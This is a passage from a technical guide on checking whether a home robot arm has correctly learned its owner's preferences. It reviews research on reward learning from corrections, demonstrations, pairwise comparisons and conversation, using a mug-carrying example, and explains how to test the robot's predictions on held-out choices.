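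They then tested the method on another 12 people, who corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its movement significantly closer to the correct one than treating every push as meaningful did. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β but did not think the robot completed the task any better, which makes sense because the method only prevents wrong learning and does not teach the robot what the person wanted.

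This method would fail in the television example. Pressing straight down is the most efficient way to bring the mug closer to the table, so β is high and the robot confidently learns the wrong reason. Bobu and colleagues found the same problem when they asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, it correctly had low confidence in every set of weights. From another, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and after one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

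Low confidence can also mislead, because the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best movement was to lower the cup to the table immediately, and people's natural movement looked like noise.

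More varied evidence helps with both problems. In the television example, the technician can borrow Ngui and colleagues' method and repeat the movement with the television off, or with the owner in another chair. If the owner no longer objects, height alone was not the problem.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. When β falls below a threshold, their robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person does so with feature traces, which are short movements from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach the robot about being over the laptop, the person starts with the mug above the laptop and moves it away, several times and in different directions.

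A neural network learns a score that falls along every trace, from the same high value at each start to the same low value at each end. Training applies the noisy choice model's formula to pairs of positions. A trace with 31 positions, the average in one experiment, supplies 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, so a few traces contain a lot of information. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then goes back to the puzzling push to set the weight.

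For the television, the owner would start each trace with the mug in front of the screen and move it out of the way, either down, up or to one side. The upward traces matter most because they clear the view while moving the mug away from the table, which distinguishes keeping the view clear from keeping the mug close to the table.

Twelve people taught three features this way in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, adding a user-taught version gave a more accurate reward function than training a neural network on expert demonstrations. This advantage disappeared when the robot started with no features and had to combine several user-taught ones. All the participants had technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse, which several disliked.

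The robot also needs data from which it can compute the feature. Ngui and colleagues found that this system learned to treat open and closed cups alike because its data contained only positions, with no information about lids. They added such attributes, along with "no preference" traces, on which the score should stay constant. A verifier should therefore find out what the robot records before asking the owner to teach it anything. For example, a robot without a microphone cannot learn about the whine of its motor from any number of traces.

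Tacit preferences raise a harder problem. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, explicitly assumes that someone who has just corrected the robot knows what they were trying to correct, but an owner who can only say "it isn't right" does not. In the 2022 study, Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach, and they acknowledge that they have not tested features people know only implicitly. They add that a person may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

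A technician could have the owner move the mug from where it bothers them most to where it stops bothering them, without asking them to name what bothers them. But these movements might reflect several concerns, so the technician would have to test the learned feature with the mug in new positions before relying on it.

### Features suggested by a language model

If the owner can't name the missing feature, a language model may be able to suggest it. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a model a person's demonstration, the robot's best attempt and a description of the scene. The model proposed the feature most likely to explain the difference and wrote code to compute it. The robot then relearned its weights, and the process repeated until its movement was close enough to the demonstration.

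In a simulated test where the missing feature was distance from a laptop, the resulting movements toward new goals scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). But the system decided when to stop by comparing movements on the true features, which nobody would have at home. The researchers suggest that a real user could judge the match instead, but that again means relying on the owner to say whether the robot has got it right.

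This system could only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a successor, FLEX, that works from typed corrections and can also widen or remove features. If the owner types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX may add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen that feature to cover all electronic devices and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In simulated navigation, FLEX scored 0.91 when the robot needed to widen a feature and 0.99 when it needed all three kinds of edit, compared with 0.59 and 0.69 for the system that only added features.

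Twelve study participants rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding their intent than either a system that only added features or one that only removed them. The researchers had chosen sensible preferences in advance, such as keeping a lit candle away from tissues. They acknowledge that FLEX fails on personal or counterintuitive preferences. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4o, which FLEX used, but even a much better model can't infer from general knowledge that this owner looks past the robot's arm to watch television.

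Each edit is also a guess about what the owner wants. Widening "laptop" to "electronics" makes the robot avoid a phone, when the owner may have been worried only about the work files on the laptop. *GIFT* (2026) describes a similar system that infers the intention behind demonstrations and applies it to new objects. The system improved results on more than 50 new objects, but its language model sometimes chose an intention that was too broad or too narrow, and the system acts even when the inference is uncertain. To check an edit like this one, a technician can put a phone on the table and see whether the owner objects when the robot goes around it.

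Removing features carries the opposite risk. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify, from demonstrations and instructions, which details the reward function should ignore. This can keep an apple that happened to be nearby from affecting the reward. But if the owner has an unusual concern they have never mentioned, the model can remove a feature the robot needs to represent it. The verifier should ask for a list of the features the model removed as well as those it added.

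### Indifference or inattention

The demonstrations past the laptop need a different approach, because the robot already has the right feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the observation that people keep a feature fairly constant when they are attending to it. Suppose the owner's four demonstrations look like this:

| Demonstration | F1, closeness to table | F2, distance from laptop | F3, uprightness |
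|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Variance | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.003 |

The owner seems to have controlled the mug's height and angle but not its distance from the laptop. With a separate β for the attention paid to each feature, the noisy choice model becomes:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β1·w1·F1 + β2·w2·F2 + β3·w3·F3)

If β2 is zero, the laptop weight drops out of the formula, so a weight of 5 fits the demonstrations as well as a weight of 0. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help distinguish between the two weights.

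Some features naturally vary more than others, so a variance of 0.087 is hard to interpret on its own. The researchers simulated people attending to each possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the person attended to it and when they didn't. Suppose a variance near 0.087 is eight times as common among simulated people who ignored the laptop as among those who attended to it. Starting from even odds, the probability that the owner wasn't attending to it is then 8/9, or 89%. The robot does this for all the features together, picks the most probable set of neglected ones and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

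When the robot learns from the original and new demonstrations together, it assumes that the owner attended to the named feature in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the original ones. The weight it gives the laptop feature therefore comes almost entirely from what the owner did after the robot mentioned the laptop.

In simulation, each teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five more on request. When the teacher had ignored one feature, asking about the features the variance test picked out worked better than asking about random ones. When the teacher had ignored two, it still worked better, but the size of the advantage depended on the pair. Height above the table was a partial exception, because teachers who attended to everything else happened to get it nearly right.

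When the researchers added irrelevant objects, including an apple and a bowl, a language model first removed any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary. This spares the owner pointless questions, but it also removes features that matter only to people with unusual tastes, so an owner who hates mugs passing over the fruit bowl would never get the chance to show it.

A third possible cause of high variance is that a feature's influence depends on the situation. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes reward functions of this kind. Suppose the laptop was closed in demonstrations 1 and 3, when the owner kept a distance of 0.2 or 0.3, and open in the other two, when the owner kept a distance of 0.7 or 0.8. The variance within each pair is only 0.005, so the owner may have been paying close attention throughout. The technician should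 sort the demonstrations by situation before concluding that the owner neglected anything.

### What happened when the robot named the feature

Merker and colleagues also tested the requests on 12 people who guided a real Franka robot arm carrying a mug. Each person taught the robot under three conditions:

- In the unguided condition, the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- In the rollout condition, it first performed the movement it currently thought best.
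- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on it.

In every condition, each participant gave three demonstrations about distance from a person and three about distance from the laptop, for a total of 216. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the request but not the robot's ability to detect what was missing.

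The learned reward function improved by 0.021 with explanations, but got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. These differences were statistically significant but small, on a scale where 0 is the worst available trip and 1 is the best. They also depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When it gave every feature the same β, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward function worse by 0.017. When it assumed in all three conditions that people had attended to the right feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

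Explanations therefore helped mainly by letting the robot assume what people were attending to. There is less evidence that they improved the demonstrations themselves, although participants said they had focused on the named feature after an explanation and often misidentified the problem after a rollout. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred explanations and five preferred the rollout, including some who found it easier to correct a movement they could see.

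Naming the feature also left room for people to interpret the request differently. The average laptop score was 0.378 without guidance and 0.380 with an explanation, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Some people thought they should show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop, while others moved as far away as they could. Two owners with the same preference could therefore teach the robot different weights.

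### When the question creates the concern

When the robot asks an owner to focus on the laptop, the request suggests that the laptop matters. An owner who had never cared about the laptop may now keep the mug far from it, to be helpful or because they have just thought of a spill. The robot then learns a large laptop weight from demonstrations that its own request produced. The Franka study could not detect this effect because the researchers had told everyone at the start to keep the mug away from electronics and people.

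Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters. This would help an owner who knows the answer, but if the preference is tacit, the robot would be replacing a leading request with a question the owner can't answer reliably.

The technician will get the best evidence before anyone mentions the laptop, so they should start by making the demonstration easier. If the robot keeps the mug level by itself, the owner only has to think about the mug's position. If the mug's distance from the laptop then becomes consistent, the earlier variation was probably due to inattention. The technician can also have the arm pass close to the laptop and see whether the owner intervenes.

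The technician should name the feature only after that, and it helps to name an unimportant one as well. Suppose the average distance from the laptop rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the technician mentions the laptop. If the average distance from an apple rises by the same amount when the technician mentions the apple, mentioning an object could by itself explain the whole change. If the distance from the apple stays at 0.5, the laptop probably matters more to the owner than the apple does.

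Repeating the demonstrations a week later without a prompt is also useful, but the results are harder to interpret. If the distance drops back to 0.5, the owner may have been obliging the technician or stopped paying attention again. If it stays at 0.8, the prompt may have uncovered an old preference or created a lasting new one. Only the demonstrations recorded before the prompt can help distinguish an old preference from a new one, so the technician should never overwrite them.

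### Warning signs

The clearest sign of a missing feature is that the robot's weights never settle as people correct it. In their 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues measured this by adding up every change in the weights. Suppose the table weight goes from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. It has moved a total of 1.1 but ended 0.1 from where it started. A weight that rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 moves 0.4 and ends 0.4 away. Weights can also wander for other reasons, such as two people disagreeing or the robot learning from accidental parts of a push.

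A robot that discards pushes it can't explain will not show this sign. Its weights don't change, so a verifier who looks only at them may conclude that the robot has finished learning. The log therefore needs to include the discarded pushes and the robot's confidence in each.

The owner can help here because the questions are about recent events. The same study asked participants whether they had needed to undo their own corrections and whether the robot had changed things that were already right.

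| Warning sign | Possible fault | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes keep undoing one another | A missing feature, accidental learning or two people who disagree | Sort the pushes by person and situation |
| Pushes continue but the weights stay still | The robot is discarding pushes it can't explain | Review the pushes with low confidence |
| The owner pushes hard but the known features barely change | A missing feature | Ask for feature traces |
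| A feature varies widely between demonstrations | Indifference, inattention or a preference that depends on the situation | Sort by situation, then make the demonstration easier |
| A preference seems settled, but the pushes return at certain times | A missing feature that usually goes along with a known one | Repeat the same movement with the surroundings changed |

The last row describes the television. Once the robot carries the mug low enough, the owner stops pushing and the robot's confidence is high. The fault may appear only when the owner moves to a lower chair and starts pushing again. The technician will find the reason sooner if the log records where the owner was sitting.

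## Choosing which behaviours to ask the user to compare

Once a robot can represent what its owner cares about, it still has to learn how much each feature matters. Pushes often don't provide enough information for this, because owners stop pushing when the robot's behaviour becomes tolerable. The robot can then ask comparison questions, where the owner watches two trips and picks one without having to describe the difference or steer the arm. An owner who can only say that a trip isn't right may still be able to tell which of two trips is better.

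A choice between two clips gives the robot at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss, and most choices give far less. Owners will answer only a limited number of questions, so it matters which clips the robot shows them.

### How an answer changes the robot's belief

The robot keeps a probability for each set of weights the owner might have. After an answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that an owner with those weights would have given that answer, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

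new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer | w)

The noisy choice model gives the probability that an owner with a given preference will pick each clip. Suppose the owner has either preference A or preference B, and the two are equally likely. An owner with preference A would pick the first clip 90% of the time, and an owner with preference B would pick it 10% of the time. If the owner picks the first clip, the odds move from even to 9 to 1 in favour of A. A second answer favouring A, to an equally informative question, raises them to 81 to 1. If the percentages are 60% and 40% instead, each answer favouring A multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so it takes six in a row to pass 9 to 1.

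The calculation treats each answer as independent of the earlier ones once the weights are known. This assumption fails if the owner is getting tired or wants to seem consistent.

### Volume removal and information gain

In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal, a rule for choosing questions. When the owner answers, the multiplication above shrinks the robot's belief in every candidate, especially candidates under which the answer was unlikely, so the total is less than 1 before rescaling. Volume removal picks the question that should reduce this total the most on average.

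In the 90/10 example, A and B each start with a belief of 0.5. If the owner picks the first clip, A keeps 0.45 and B keeps 0.05, so the answer removes 0.5 in total. If the two clips are identical, the owner is equally likely to pick either, so A and B both keep 0.25 and the answer again removes 0.5. The robot learns nothing from the identical clips, because its beliefs in A and B shrink equally, but both questions get the same score under the rule.

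Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with identical clips always gets the best possible score under volume removal. They proposed choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − owner's average uncertainty about the answer

Both terms are in bits. For a choice made with probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. In the 90/10 example, the robot assigns both answers equal probability, so its uncertainty is 1. The owner, who knows which trip they like, has an uncertainty of 0.47. The gain is therefore 0.53 bits.

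| Chance of picking the first clip under A | Under B | Average belief removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% (identical clips) | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 95% | 30% | 0.47 | 0.37 bits |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score and ranks them above the fourth, even though the fourth is much more useful than the second or third. The method can still work in practice because the best question is hard to search for, and the search often stops at a decent question without finding the useless one.

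Information gain favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the owner can give easily. To learn how fast an arm should move, a robot that only tries to halve the possibilities might ask about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. In the mug example, if the laptop weight is equally likely to be 2 or 0, a choice between the detour and the direct route gives 0.04 bits. The technician could instead show one trip directly over the laptop and one as far away as the table allows, with the far trip 1 point worse on the other features. An owner with a weight of 2 would pick the far trip 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 0 would pick it 27% of the time. This question gives 0.16 bits, nearly four times as much.

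### Tests of the two rules

In simulations with 100 randomly chosen reward functions, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks they tried, including driving and reaching with a robot arm. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes when answering the information-gain questions, especially early on.

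The researchers then tested real people, 15 on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each rule and shuffled together. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. The researchers did not compare the learned behaviours on the physical arm.

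Before asking the questions, the researchers had participants rank the features, described in plain language, to encourage them to be consistent. That makes sense for comparing two rules, but it meant participants had already put their preferences into words, so the study doesn't show how well either rule works for a tacit preference.

Both rules look only one question ahead, since planning the best whole sequence takes too much computation. The 2019 paper claimed that information gain would still come close to the best sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which shares most of its authors with the earlier paper, says that information gain has no such guarantee when the robot chooses each question in response to earlier answers. The evidence for information gain is therefore experimental.

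### Starting from demonstrations

A demonstration gives the robot information about every feature at once, so it makes a good starting point. The 2020 paper describes a robot that forms its first belief from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. The paper proves that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the owner gives it, but the robot can choose more informative questions after seeing one.

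In simulation, asking ten questions after one demonstration worked as well as asking 20 to 35 questions, depending on the task, with no demonstration. But for the Fetch arm, which is hard to steer, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm both ways. They preferred the robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the one that had learned from five demonstrations. The robot trained only on demonstrations had often put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and it sometimes didn't reach for the goal at all when the obstacle was closer than in training. But people did not find the comparisons easier. The robot took about 45 seconds to produce each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting.

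A belief based on demonstrations is also unreliable about anything the owner neglected while demonstrating. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct for this before the robot asks its first question. If the owner neglected the laptop, as in the earlier example, the robot keeps what it learned about the mug's height and angle, discards what it inferred about the laptop, and assumes that the apple hardly matters. Nearly all of its remaining uncertainty is then about the laptop, so information gain selects clips that differ in distance from it. In simulation, this starting belief outperformed the usual one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The method depends on correctly identifying what the owner neglected. If the robot wrongly concludes that the owner neglected the mug's height, it discards good evidence and has to ask about the height again.

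Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature to focus on. Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, and both the corrected belief and the explanation significantly improved what the robot learned. The explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload. However, the researchers had told participants what to prefer and had given the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test tacit preferences or the robot's ability to make that diagnosis itself.

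An explanation can also limit or distort what the robot learns. If people consider only the mug's distance from the laptop, the robot learns that they care about distance but not how far they would let the mug tilt to increase it. That trade-off decided whether the coffee spilled on the cluttered table. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but results then declined. People may also not follow the instruction to focus on one feature, and one participant said they "liked balancing" the features. If an owner told to focus on the laptop picks the direct route because the detour tips the mug, the robot will conclude that they don't mind the mug being near the laptop. The technician can avoid this by dropping the instruction after the first few questions.

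### Rankings and "about equal"

An owner can also rank three or more clips. The usual model treats ranking three clips as picking the best, then the better of the remaining two. For trips that score 4.4, 3.9 and 3.4, the chance of ranking all three correctly is 0.51 × 0.62, or about 32%, compared with 17% for guessing. Three clips have six possible orders, so a ranking can supply up to 2.6 bits of information, but the owner has to remember all three clips.

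Another option is to let the owner answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in score that a person notices. When one trip scores higher than another by a gap g:

P(picks the better trip) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − g)]

P(picks the worse trip) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + g)]

The remaining probability goes to "about equal". If δ is 1 and the detour leads the direct route by 0.5, the user chooses the detour 38% of the time, the direct route 18% and "about equal" 44%. In a forced choice, the user would wrongly choose the direct route 38% of the time.

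In simulation, the extra option reduced wrong answers under both rules. It also stopped volume removal from favouring identical clips, since anyone shown those would say they were equal. But the user studies used only forced choices, so they don't show how real people would use the option. A technician should offer it, because forcing a choice hides indifference, but should watch for owners who use it to get through the questions faster.

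### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, such as the time a question takes to answer, from each question's information gain. The robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every available question. They proved that stopping then is optimal, because later questions can't be expected to make up for the loss from asking another one.

Suppose the robot has a supply of 90/10 questions and asks one only if the expected information gain exceeds 0.05 bits. The expected gain is 0.53 bits for the first question, 0.21 for the second, and only 0.03 for a third if the first two answers match, so the robot stops after two. Somebody has to decide how much information justifies taking the owner's time, and the researchers tested the rule only on simulated people.

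The robot stops asking when its own model predicts that more questions wouldn't be useful, but it may still have learned the wrong preference. In this example, it stops when it calculates a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If the owner is less decisive than the robot assumes and would answer 60/40, the chance of being wrong after two matching answers is 31%. A verifier should therefore never pass a robot just because it has no further questions.

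### Changing the scene as well as the movement

The methods described so far compare movements in a fixed scene, but some preferences show up only when the scene changes. For example, laptop weights of 2 and 5 both favour the detour on the clear table but favour different routes on the cluttered one. If the two weights are equally likely, asking about these routes yields 0.07 bits of information on the clear table and 0.09 on the cluttered one.

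*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such scenes. It takes several very different sets of weights that fit the answers so far, plans the best path for each, and picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain. It then repeats this with the objects in other positions to look for the most informative scene.

They tested it with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each method. The table shows the median correlation between the learned scores and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

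| How the system chose questions | Carrying coffee over a table | Delivering food by road |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random movements in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess, in one scene | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead over random scenes on the coffee task was not statistically significant. Participants found its questions easier and less demanding than those of the other two methods. But the researchers had again assigned the preferences, such as avoiding electronics, and the clips were arrows drawn over a picture of the scene. The results show that the system can quickly recover a preference that people know and are trying to express.

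### Letting the owner see the robot improve

Choosing clips by information gain can leave the owner answering question after question without seeing progress. The most informative clips are often ones that score equally under the robot's current weights, because the owner's answer breaks the tie. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such clips can all be mediocre even when the robot knows the preference well. The robot can also choose questions specifically to show the owner what it has learned, which a later section covers.

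Dennler and colleagues started from CMA-ES, an established search method that generates new behaviours around the ones a person has ranked highly. The behaviours improve over time but tend to look alike, which makes them hard to rank. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, generates many candidates in the same promising region, sorts them into groups and shows the owner a clip of the one at the centre of each group, so that the clips are both good and clearly different.

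In simulation, information gain learned the preference more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when the robot described each behaviour with four or eight numbers, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. With 32, CMA-ES-IG chose a set of clips in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and to teach a small social robot to make emotional gestures. They ranked three clips at a time according to their own tastes.

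| Method | Robot adapted to me (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People significantly preferred CMA-ES-IG to both alternatives, although it was not significantly easier to use than information gain. Participants used their own preferences, so nobody could check whether the robot had learned them correctly. The robots in this study represented each behaviour with four or six numbers. Information gain was more accurate in simulations in that range, so people may have preferred a method that learned slightly less well.

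A technician could use CMA-ES-IG for teaching, since owners who see progress may be more willing to continue. It is weaker for checking what the robot has learned, because it searches near what the owner already likes and so may never show them a very different movement that they would like more.

### Asking in words

Language models can question owners directly, and a spoken answer can convey far more than a choice between clips. An answer such as "Cold, always" settles every future choice between a hot and a cold drink. The owner can also mention things the robot has no feature for. In an example from Hyk and Saisubramanian, one answer was to avoid caffeine after 2 pm. A robot whose features don't include the time of day could not learn this from any number of clips.

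The CLIPR system starts with sample requests and possible responses. A language model looks for differences between the responses, such as temperature or sweetness, that the conversation hasn't settled, and asks the user about them. It stops at a set limit or when it judges that it has enough information, then writes the answers as numbered rules. If its decisions later become less accurate than usual, it can ask another question and propose a revision. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last change. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

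In a study with 30 people, CLIPR made the right choice in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations. GATE, which also asks questions but keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules, was right in 69.5%, and CIPHER, which learns from corrections, was right in 61.4%. In new kinds of situations, CLIPR (87.3%) and GATE (85.3%) did not differ significantly. The researchers kept the preferences fixed across the three methods.

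Almost all participants (96.7%) agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. This check has the same weakness as asking whether the robot has got it right, because people can confirm that a list contains what they said but can't easily notice that it lacks something they have never put into words. CLIPR writes its rules from people's answers, so a preference they can't state is unlikely to appear. Such a list could include "Keep the mug away from my laptop", but not the size of the laptop weight unless the owner knew it.

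A robot can also learn preferences without asking people to describe them. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that watches which tasks people do themselves and which they hand over. It estimates the physical and mental demands of each task, so it can learn, for example, that someone usually asks for help when a task involves walking. When a request is vague, the robot suggests a specific task, such as bringing a cup. It can learn a pattern that the person has never mentioned, but the pattern concerns which tasks to do, not how the arm should move.

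For the mug robot, the technician can use conversation to find out which features and situations matter, and comparisons to find the weights. The technician should run some of the comparisons before the conversation, so that it can't influence the user's answers.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The clips differ in too many ways | The owner hesitates or asks what to look at | Trade one feature against one other |
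| Video stands in for the real arm | Answers change when the arm performs the same trips | Repeat the most important questions in the kitchen |
| The order of the clips affects the choice | The owner picks the second clip much more than half the time | Randomise the order and repeat some pairs in reverse |
| The owner is tired | Answers become faster and harder to predict, or "about equal" takes over | Stop and continue another day |
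| The clips differ only in features the robot knows | The owner reliably prefers one of two trips that the robot scores equally | Look for a missing feature |

The clips can be too simple. Bıyık and colleagues suggest scoring pairs higher when one feature differs much more than the others, which makes the question clearer. But if two trips differ only in distance from the laptop, owners with weights of 2 and 5 on distance will both tend to pick the trip that stays further away. To find the size of the weight, the technician has to make something else, such as the mug's angle, get worse as the distance grows.

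Video is sometimes unavoidable. Merker and colleagues used simulated clips because it isn't safe for a real arm to perform every movement the robot might ask about. A safety filter would limit the arm to acceptable movements, but Merker and colleagues cite evidence that robots trained only on these overrate behaviour that people would reject. The technician can show the risky trips on a screen and the safe ones on the arm, though a silent simulation will hide the whine of the arm's motor.

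Tung and colleagues randomised the order of the methods they tested, and Bıyık and colleagues shuffled the questions. This keeps order from favouring one method but doesn't measure how order affects one person's choices. With a single owner, the technician has to check this directly by randomising the order of the clips and counting how often the owner picks the second one. An owner unaffected by order would pick the second clip in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time.

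The last mistake in the table is the hardest to notice, because the owner's answers can be consistent and the robot's confidence can rise as it should. The technician can test for it by choosing two trips that match on every feature the robot measures but differ in some other way, such as which side of the owner's chair the arm passes. The robot predicts a 50% chance of the owner choosing each trip. If the owner picks the same one nine times out of ten, with the order randomised, the robot is probably failing to measure something the owner cares about. Choosing pairs by information gain would never produce this test, because the robot's model treats the answer as uninformative.

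## Testing the robot's predictions on new choices

A robot can assign high confidence to the wrong preference, so the verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's own model. The most direct way to get it is to test the robot's predictions on choices it hasn't learned from.

### Running the test

1. Before training, the technician sets some trips aside. The robot never learns what the owner thinks of them.
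2. After training, the technician freezes the weights and pairs up the reserved trips. For each pair, the robot records which trip it expects the owner to pick, and with what probability.
3. The owner watches both trips in random order and picks one. Neither the owner nor the person running the session has seen the predictions.
4. The technician counts the correct predictions and compares the total with what guessing would achieve and with what a model of the average owner achieves.

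The technician should reserve whole trips for the test, not just pairs of trips. Thirty recorded trips make 435 pairs. If the technician reserves 100 of those pairs at random, the robot will already have seen almost every trip in the test as part of another pair.

The recorded probabilities can also show whether the robot is overconfident. If it gives its picks an average probability of 0.75, about 15 of 20 should be right. If the probabilities imply 19 correct picks and the robot gets 14, it has probably overestimated how well it has learned the owner's preferences, or how decisive the owner is.

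A reserved set can test the robot only once. If the robot fails and then learns from the owner's answers, the next test needs new trips. Retesting until the robot passes also makes a lucky pass more likely. A robot that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of 20 right on one attempt, and about a 6% chance of doing so at least once in three.

### How many choices the test needs

Suppose the robot gets 16 of 20 right. Guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time, so the robot has almost certainly learned something. How much it has learned is far less clear, because 20 choices are a small sample of all the choices the owner could make. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. With p as the share correct, n as the number of choices and z = 1.96, one standard formula is:

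interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct predictions | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many choices, which soon becomes impractical with a real arm. If each comparison involves two half-minute trips, 100 comparisons take 100 minutes, not counting the time to reset the table. *ROIAL* (2020), which describes a method for learning how people like to walk in a motorised exoskeleton, lists limited data from time-intensive experiments among the main challenges. A technician who can collect only 20 choices should report the interval along with the score.

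### Comparing with the average owner

A robot can predict an owner's choices better than chance without having learned anything about that owner, because some trips are better for almost anyone. In the lottery study described earlier, an AI agent that had no information about the person still predicted 65% of their choices. A robot could score 80% just by assuming that people dislike spilled coffee. The technician therefore needs to compare the robot's predictions with a second set, made with weights fitted to many other owners or, if those aren't available, with the factory weights.

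Suppose the average owner's weights get 13 of the 20 right and the robot's get 16. The two sets of weights make the same prediction for 13 of the pairs, so the comparison depends on the other seven. The robot is right on five of those and the average owner's weights on two. If the two were equally good, the robot would be right on at least five of the seven about 23% of the time, so this test doesn't show that the robot predicts the owner's choices any better than the average owner's weights do. For a clearer result, a technician should add pairs on which the two predictions differ. The technician should score those pairs separately, because they are harder than the choices the owner normally faces.

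Averages can hide differences between people. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), six people tried different gaits in an exoskeleton. Opposing measures of stability predicted different people's preferences, so a rule that suited one person would have misled the designers about another.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose what a robot should do from five reasonable actions, picking more than one if they liked several equally. The researchers then had 18 AI models predict each person's choices, with and without a profile of that person based on a questionnaire about personality, trust in robots and other traits. The profiles raised every model's overall score, by 2 to 17 points out of 100.

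Those gains are probably too high. For each person and model, the researchers tried ten versions of the profile and reported the best score, so they used the test answers to choose the profile. Some versions lowered the score. For one participant, one model scored 51 without a profile and between 33 and 38 when given any single trait. The researchers had also picked the ten participants from a group of 20 because their questionnaire answers differed most. A stricter test in the same study used lessons drawn from 100 scenes and scored the predictions on 850 others. The five models in that test gained a further 1 to 9 points.

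The study also shows why the technician should work out how often guessing would be right for the particular question asked. Participants picked 2.24 of the five actions on average, so a random action would have been acceptable to them about 45% of the time. When a person must choose between two trips, a random guess at their choice is right 50% of the time.

### When owners contradict themselves

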